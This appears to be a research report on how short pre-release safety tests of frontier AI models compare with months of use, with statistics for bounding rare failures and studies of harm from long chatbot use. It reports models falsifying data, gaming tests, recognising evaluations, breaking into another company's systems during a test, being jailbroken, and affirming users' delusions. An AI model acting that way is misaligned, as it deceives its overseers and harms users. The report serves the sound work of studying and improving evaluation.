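# Short safety tests before release and long use afterwards: what the gap hides in AI models, and how to close it

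## How long models are tested and how long they are used

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before a model is released, the developer's staff and sometimes outside organisations test what it can do and how it behaves. This testing, usually called pre-deployment evaluation, helps the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Where the length of outside testing is public, it has mostly lasted three days to three weeks per model, while use after release goes on for months.

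### What an evaluation is and who runs it

An evaluator gives the model questions, tasks or staged situations and scores the results. Some evaluations measure ability, mostly in fields where misuse could do great harm. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions on practical laboratory work. The model scored 52.0%, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. Other evaluations test for bad conduct. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, ran a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra through a simulated research job 10,000 times and found falsified data in 17 runs. The result is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026); a system card is a developer's report of test results, published alongside a release.

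Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. A few dozen organisations worldwide do external evaluations. Besides SecureBio and Apollo, they include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks a model can complete unaided, and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

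Outside evaluators work largely on the developer's terms. In September 2026, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found no law requiring developers to give them access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discloses that METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access and usage. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on non-public information. The developer also decides when testing starts and when the model ships.

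### From checkpoint to public release

Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and evaluators often receive more than one. They may also get a variant without trained refusals ("helpful-only" or "railfree"), which lets them measure what the model could do if a user got past its safeguards. METR had both the final checkpoint and a railfree variant of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Safety tests sometimes use a different version of a model from the one released. Anthropic ran one resource-intensive check, for reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, on a pre-final snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the released model to give similar results. That expectation is probably reasonable for a trait that would emerge gradually in training, but less so for safeguards, which a developer can change in the last days before launch. In six hours of expert effort, UK AISI found a universal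 jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting round its safeguards. OpenAI reported a fix, and its outside testers confirmed it, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration.

The developer's own staff and systems usually use the model next, a stage called internal deployment. OpenAI first required Astra to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether it keeps to what people intend and permit), then restricted its use for an initial period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Harm can occur this early. In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* described how OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argued that release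 to outsiders is no longer the barrier that matters.

The developer next releases the model to chosen outside users, and then to the public. The interval between the two releases can be very short. OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and announced that paying users and developers would get it over the coming days. Testing can also continue during limited release. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to trusted organisations on 26 June 2026, and SecureBio assessed its biology safeguards only after that, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse over 90%. Some models stay in limited release. Anthropic reserves direct access to Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

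### The documented evaluation windows

The evaluation window is the time evaluators have with a model before the decision on it. Developers often leave it out of their system cards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the publicly known windows and quotes the source document for most of them. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so it's best to check a row against the original document before relying on it. The GPT-5.5 row matches SecureBio's own report.

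| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days | METR's report, via miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI's system card, via miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini, Apr 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | both documents, via miclchen |
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | METR | three weeks | METR's report, via miclchen |
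| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | two weeks | METR's report, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Anthropic's system card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card, via miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | US CAISI | one week | Anthropic's system card, via miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days (2–9 April) | SecureBio |
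| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | Apollo | 3 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days (6 calendar days) | SecureBio's disclosure, via NPR |

Sometimes an outside tester gets no time with a model before release. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 before its release, but Anthropic left the institute out of pre-release testing for Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

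The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most of the serious risks and methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. SecureBio had four business days with Astra, a fifth of that period, although OpenAI had agreed to five. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, or about 15 business days, which is the longest stretch of work in the table.

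Press reports describe a steep decline in testing time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers of o3 had only days, according to the summary in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper's sources, who were involved in the process, attributed the change to competition. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. In July 2026 testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

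The table only partly supports this. METR had o3, the model in the Financial Times story, for at least 15 days, and METR's testing windows grew between September 2024 and August 2025. GPT-4's six months are also hard to compare with the other windows, because OpenAI has disclosed when it began recruiting outside experts (August 2022, about seven months before launch) but not how long each of them had the model. The evidence for a more recent decline looks stronger, since no 2026 window in the table exceeds eight days. But even that comparison is between different evaluators doing different work, and it includes only the windows that became public.

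### Days of access and days of work

Evaluators can have access to a model for longer than they spend testing it. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, during which three experts with doctorates spent about 22 hours in total questioning it by hand, or a little over seven hours each. The rest of the evidence came from automated tests. CAISI had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week, which included at least two to three days of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

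The time between first access and release can also overstate how long a model was tested. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, shared preliminary results on 1 August, and saw the model released on 7 August. That is four weeks from first access to release, but METR counts three weeks of evaluation. Apollo received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026. The model was released on 5 February, but Apollo had less time to test it than those dates imply. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

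The rate at which testers can send requests to a model matters as much as the number of days they have. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single access point with other testers, quickly hit its cap on the rate of requests, and cannot finish large tests before release. Apollo had high-throughput access to Astra on two of its three days. UK AISI also had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how easily overseers can monitor the model when it carries out multi-step tasks with tools.

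Interpreting results also takes time, and faster access does little to shorten it. METR tried to estimate how long a task, measured in human working time, GPT-5.6 Sol can complete in half of its attempts. In many runs the model had exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. The estimate was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither number robust. Someone judging a test result should therefore look for the checkpoint, the dates of access, the rate limit and the hours of expert work. SecureBio has committed to publishing which configurations it tested and for how long, and to stating when its access was too limited to support a judgement.

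### Deployment lifetimes

A model's deployment lifetime runs from public release until the developer withdraws it. For recent models, only upper and lower limits on the time in use so far are available. The upper limit is the time from release to the present. The lower limit is the time from release to the arrival of a successor, although the developer can keep offering the older model after that. Claude Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after 73 days, and Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release after 69 days. The next table uses the upper limit.

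| Model | Longest outside window listed above | Release to 5 December 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 days | 485 days | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 days | 376 days | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 days | 303 days | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 days | about 90 days | 15 |

Astra's ratio is low because the model is new. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, announced results from internal evaluations run in the previous few days. OpenAI's staff had therefore been testing some version of Astra for at least 27 days by the limited release on 3 September. SecureBio had six calendar days for testing, and Apollo had three. Public release followed the limited release within days, so Astra had been in use for about 90 days by 5 December, if it stayed available throughout.

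That is 15 days of use for each day SecureBio had, 30 for each of Apollo's, and a little over three for each day of OpenAI's own testing. If Astra stays in use for a full year, the figures become roughly 61, 122 and 14. The developer's own ratio is much the smallest, which is one reason to ask what in-house testers did with their weeks and not only how long outsiders had. (Developers also update models while they are on offer, so one lifetime may cover several versions.)

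### Less time and less exposure

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap between tests and real use mainly to test conditions. They write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. For example, when Apollo tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about the model either way.

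Even if no model could tell a test from real use, the test would still cover too little time and too little exposure. The ratios above compare elapsed time. Exposure is the amount of use a model has had, counted in conversations, tasks or user-months.

The gap in exposure is far larger than the gap in days. As of February 2026, at least 700 million people used leading AI systems each week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If one model had 1% of those users and each had one conversation a week, which are guesses to show the scale, that would make 7 million conversations a week, or 1 million a day. In the research job described earlier, Apollo ran Astra 10,000 times under ordinary instructions and another 20,000 times with a warning about the harm that false data would do. The hypothetical model's users would have 30,000 conversations in about 43 minutes. In 90 days they would have 90 million,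 which is 3,000 times Apollo's total, although the ratio of days is only 30.

Testers can miss rare failures if they run a model too few times. Astra falsified data in 0.17% of the ordinary runs. Apollo had run GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 times on the same job, which was enough because that model falsified data in 36 of the runs. In 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would most likely have seen no falsification, since the expected number is 0.17. More runs solve this problem, and they can be done in parallel, so a short testing period can reveal a lot if testers have generous access. Testers can also widen access in stages and monitor use after release to look for failures they could not produce beforehand.

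A short test misses any failure whose onset time, the length of use before it appears, is longer than the test. Running more copies in parallel does not help. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, and it produced the first working attack after 29 hours, using up to 64 subordinate agents. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. A test that stopped after one day would have recorded no exploit, and starting a hundred copies together would not have taken any of them past hour 24. The same problem applies to changes in a person who talks to a model every day. If harm takes 30 days of use to appear, a six-day test will miss it whether the evaluator recruits ten people or ten thousand. To catch it, evaluators need a longer test, a credible way to simulate the missing weeks, an earlier sign that predicts the harm, or follow-up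 of the same users after release.

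## Working out what a clean test rules out

A clean test, in which the failure under study never occurs, still lets evaluators estimate an upper limit on how often that failure would occur in use. The limit depends mostly on how many separate runs they made and how long each lasted.

### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and a failure in one conversation makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. Each conversation is clean with probability 1 − p. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so all n conversations in a test are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is the remainder:

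1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p this is very close to 1 − e^(−np), where np is the expected number of failures. The test has a 63% chance of showing the failure if np is 1, and a 95% chance if np is 3. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, derived the same formula for control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), counting each input to the program as a trial.

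If a model fails in 0.17% of runs, the rate at which Astra falsified data, a test of 100 runs has a 16% chance of showing the failure. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1 million. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives this as an example of a failure that even their very large tests would probably miss. They would need 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it.

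### The rule of three

Evaluators usually know that the test came out clean but don't know p. They can find the highest p that would still give a clean result a 5% chance, the usual threshold for a surprising result, by solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, surgeons in Cologne, recommended that other surgeons use it for samples above 30 and remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero.

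After 10,000 clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the model (an assumed figure), a failure at that rate would happen 30,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 300 million clean test conversations.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true rate may be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later calculations. Suppose none of 20 kinds of failure appeared in the 10,000 conversations. Adding their separate bounds gives 60 in 10,000, but the same data limit their combined rate to 3 in 10,000.

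The rule also assumes that graders notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles. Williams and colleagues allowed for this when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%. They set their threshold at 0.00286%, nearly seven times higher, because they trusted their audit to find a new type only once it had occurred ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types.

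How much a clean result should change anyone's mind depends on how rare the failure is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security firm APIsec's research lab, compares two hypotheses: that a model fails at a given rate, and that it fails half as often. On 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the model fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Kaur audited eight evaluation suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

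Better attacks can provide more evidence than extra prompts. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide in a test to distinguish a model that misbehaves on 0.1% of prompts from one that misbehaves on 0.05%. These success rates are hypothetical, though, and an evaluator would have to measure them on both safe and unsafe models before drawing such a strong conclusion from one failed campaign.

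### Why near-duplicate prompts count for less

The formulas above assume independent trials, but a hundred rewordings of one question mostly test whether the model can handle that question. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers in each group of related prompts. The correlation ρ is 0 if answers within a group are no more alike than answers from different groups, and 1 if they always agree. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

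*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, used 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones. For a failure with the same correlation, seeing no failures in those answers would put an upper bound of 0.74% on the failure rate, rather than the 0.125% that the raw count suggests.

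Asking the same prompts again soon stops helping, because repeated answers to one prompt can never count for more than 1/ρ independent answers, where ρ is the correlation between those answers. With a correlation of 0.258, the study's 120 prompts could never count for more than about 465 independent answers. The limit can be much lower. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items repeatedly. For the model whose ratings were most correlated, going from ten ratings per item to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

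A clean test can't be used to estimate ρ for the failure in question, because every score is the same. The cautious assumption is perfect correlation, in which case each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes. The 120 prompts would then give a bound of 2.5%.

Failures can cluster around one detail of a problem. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 variants of each of several school maths problems by changing the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to low reasoning effort, occurred in variants containing the fraction 2/7. A tester who kept the fraction fixed at another value and varied everything else could have run thousands of variants and missed most of the failures.

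Repeats are still useful for finding rare answers to a risky prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording could also shift the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude, so close variants are worth running even though they add little to the effective sample size.

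### Failures that need time

Let F(t) be the share of eventual failures that begin within t days. A test that runs for w days can show only the share F(w), however many copies run in parallel.

In the simplest case the hazard is constant, so anyone not yet affected has the same chance of becoming affected each day. Then F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/M), where M is the median onset time. If the median is 60 days, a 14-day test covers 1 − 2^(−14/60), or about 15% of the failures. The table's last column instead assumes that the hazard is zero for 30 days and constant afterwards, with the same median of 60 days. In that case, a 14-day test covers none of the failures.

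| Test window | Share shown, constant hazard | Share shown, minimum onset of 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 0% |
| 6 days | 7% | 0% |
| 14 days | 15% | 0% |
| 21 days | 22% | 0% |
| 45 days | 41% | 29% |
| 90 days | 65% | 75% |

The top two rows match the windows Apollo and SecureBio had with Astra, and 21 days is the longest outside window on record.

Onset time also changes the rule of three. If a share q of users would eventually come to harm, and a fraction F(w) of those cases appear within w days, the probability of at least one case appearing in a test of n users over w days is 1 − (1 − qF(w))^n. A clean result leaves an upper bound on q of about 3/(nF(w)). If 1,000 people use a model for 14 days and none comes to harm, the bound on harm within those 14 days is 0.3%. With a constant hazard and a median onset of 60 days, the bound on eventual harm is 2%, and recruiting more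 people would lower it. With a minimum onset of 30 days, F(14) is zero and the test sets no bound on eventual harm.

A clean short test can't distinguish these two cases. To learn F, someone has to follow the same users or long-running agents for weeks.

Butler and Finelli recognized this difficulty in software testing. Their formula assumes a constant chance of failure per input. If that chance changes over time, they wrote, testers must put the system into a state that matches each point of its working life and test it there. For an AI model, that could mean loading weeks of saved conversation before the test. This may reproduce the model's side of a long relationship, but not the user's.

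Testers can sometimes fit a long period of use into a short test. Butler and Finelli estimated how long it would take to test a program against a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission, assuming each test input takes a tenth of a second. The expected time was 1.14 million years for a program that receives ten inputs a second in use, but 16 days for one that receives a single input a month. Compressing time works when a failure depends on the number of inputs rather than on how much time passes. A scripted user can send an agent a month of messages in far less than a month, but nobody can speed up the growth of a person's dependence on a chatbot.

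### Forecasting failures too rare to appear

Two prompts can both get a harmless answer even if one had a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a harmful one and the other had a one-in-fifty chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, used near misses like the second to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

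Jones and colleagues measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. They converted each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as the prompt becomes riskier. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer prompts.

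In an invented example, the riskiest prompt's score rises by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the riskiest prompt in 1,000 scores −1.5, it has about a 1% chance of getting a bad answer. The riskiest in 100,000 should then score −0.5, a 19% chance. A test of 1,000 prompts might well produce no bad answers, and its scores could still be used to predict that a set of 100,000 would include a prompt that fails about one time in five.

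The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used tests of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% did. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

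The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The team also never forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead, and a developer with 10,000 test conversations and 100 million real ones a day would have to forecast four orders ahead to cover even the first day.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the assumptions in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. It was about 60 times too low in one case, which they chose because the error was large.

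The line may bend, but a worse problem is that the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test of 44 prompts has about a 13% chance of including one, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance. If the ordinary prompts carry little information about the attacks, no analysis of their scores will reveal the danger.

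Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model so that its highest risk scores follow the line more closely. In that experiment, fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. They have done this only with models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

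Other researchers deliberately make failures more frequent, then correct for it. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make it less safe, sampled its answers, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. They could estimate harm rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain sampling needs. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators usually lack.

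Plain sampling takes about 10 million runs to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%. Kim and colleagues cut the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 on maths problems by sampling more heavily from the inputs that caused failures. But their method relies on failures already found, and a completely clean test provides none.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) avoid both requirements in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They break a rare event into more likely steps, so that a one-in-1,000 event becomes, for example, three successive one-in-ten events. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers. But they drew the prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they say the results are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in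 deployment.

If one of these methods forecasts a rise to 19%, a developer has reason to act before anything goes wrong. A low forecast is weaker evidence, given how the method did on WildChat, and probably shouldn't replace the rule-of-three bound.

### Rates too low to verify

Engineers who put software into aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's one-in-a-billion target implies about one failure in 10 billion hours, which they convert to 1.14 million years. Testing ten thousand copies in parallel would still take 114 years.

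Butler and Finelli also examined extrapolation, in which programmers fix one bug after another and a model of the falling failure rate predicts how reliable the program will become. In one program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bugs. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

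A language model's output probabilities show how close it came to failing, whereas a test of a control program showed only whether each output was right or wrong. Jones and colleagues use this extra information to make their forecast. The forecast still has to be checked, and checking it for a failure rate of one in a billion would take billions of conversations.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar limit by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, an observer with no prior knowledge should believe that its chance of running for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). It therefore has an even chance of lasting another t₀. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean conversations there is an even chance that the next 10,000 will be clean, and a chance of about 1 in 10,000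 that the next 100 million will be.

Strong prior evidence could improve those odds, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that developers could supply it. A good record with earlier products helps less than it seems to. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who started with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four safe models, the observer should put the chance that the fifth is safe at 5 in 6, provided it resembles the first four.

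Safety engineers have largely accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite UK nuclear industry guidelines that forbid assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers therefore add separate safety mechanisms, so that an accident requires more than one failure.

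Such testing is less impractical for a chat model, because conversations are short and can run in parallel. But verifying a failure rate of one in a billion would take 3 billion clean conversations. At an assumed one cent each, they would cost $30 million, not including checking the answers. With 100 million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would still occur about every ten days.

### Sorting hidden failures by what reveals them

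Even a very large and very long test would miss some failures, because the conditions of use differ from those of the test. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a product's reliability always depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

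A model may also recognise the test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own runs, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. This shows that the model can tell the difference when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result. But if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, p is zero during the test, whatever its value in use, and increasing n will not help.

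Evaluators can look for signs of which problem they have. If failures per hour rise as runs get longer, elapsed time matters. If the same request produces more failures in real traffic than in a staged test, the more likely causes are the surroundings or the model's recognition of the test. One failure may also need several remedies. For example, detecting a rare harm that takes a month to appear requires many users and a long follow-up.

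| What would reveal the failure | Why a clean test missed it | Remedy that fits | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposure | The failure is too rare for the number of independent runs, as Astra's falsified data would have been in 100 runs | More runs on more varied prompts; sampling aimed at risky inputs; staged rollout with monitoring for rates too low to test | Near-copies of prompts already used |
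| More elapsed time | Onset comes after the window closes, as with Astra's browser attack, which took 29 hours | Longer tests with the same users or agents; simulation of the missing weeks; follow-up of the same users after release | More copies in parallel |
| Changed surroundings | New tools, instructions or kinds of user arrived after the test | Retesting after each important change; monitoring for changes that nobody announced | A longer test in the old surroundings |
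| Conditions the model does not take for a test | The model recognises the test and behaves differently | Replay of real conversations; realistic tools and tasks; monitoring of real use | More runs of a test the model recognises |

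## Testing for harm that builds up with use

A model's trained weights don't change between updates, so past use can affect its behaviour only through the current conversation and any notes saved from earlier ones. Testers can reproduce that text in hours, but not the changes in the user that come with long use.

### How a history of use causes harm

The simplest way for harm to build up is through a long conversation. In August 2025, after reports of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happens or how long a conversation must be before it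 starts. Two months later, it reported that an update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80% in its own tests. The Decoder cited another result from OpenAI's own tests, over 95% reliability in longer, harder conversations.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the effect of conversation length. It took conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots and gave the same messages to newer models, varying how much of the earlier conversation came first. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% with 350 more messages of history. A longer history can contain more bad replies for the model to copy, so the team also controlled for how often the chatbot had already misbehaved. Each extra 100 messages still went with about 4 percentage points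 more delusional replies and about 6 points more relational ones, such as professions of romantic feeling.

Longer conversations can make some models less safe and others safer. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did badly and tended to get worse as the conversation history grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant did well and intervened more strongly as it grew. A short test would have understated the difference between the two groups.

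Stored memory can carry a change in behavior into later sessions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes a case in OpenClaw, an AI agent that saves notes to a file. Over a session of routine-looking requests, the agent began to act more directly, ask for confirmation less and do more by default. It then wrote these habits into its memory file, where they would shape the next session. No single message caused the change, so a tester who checked messages one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

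Models can also lack memory where it would help. OpenAI noted in its August statement that someone may express suicidal intent in one chat and then open another. It has since given ChatGPT short safety summaries of earlier context. OpenAI reports that safe-response performance on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

In mutual reinforcement, a user voices a suspicion, the model agrees, and the user takes the agreement as evidence and returns with a larger claim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, found this in real conversations with Claude. Some users built elaborate stories of surveillance and asked whether they were crazy, and the model affirmed these stories with words such as "CONFIRMED". Distorted beliefs most often formed when the model agreed with what the user already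 thought, and in most groups of such conversations the distortion grew as the chat went on.

Users can come to depend on a model even if it behaves identically every day. Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it, and dependence can develop when people want something more while liking it less. People can also lose skills they stop practising. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of cancer specialists, whose immediate gains in performance hid a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgement.

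### What long studies can show about cause

Sharma and colleagues have by far the largest sample. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the assistant would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. If there were 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would carry this risk. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that the user had actually adopted distorted beliefs.

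The team could see only single transcripts, so it could count risky conversations but couldn't tell whether the same person came back worse a week later, or whether Claude had caused a belief or the user already held it. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who sends feedback may also have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so approval is a poor guide to harm that builds up slowly, as OpenAI also learned from its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

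Randomised trials can give better evidence about cause, but only for whatever the researchers assigned at random. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. People who chose to spend longer with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people.

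Participants chose their own daily time, which ranged from 1 to 28 minutes, so that result can't show whether heavy use made people lonely or people who were becoming lonely chatted more. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what a month without one would have done. When the researchers controlled for daily use, loneliness fell slightly over the month, but they warn that holidays or the season might explain the drop.

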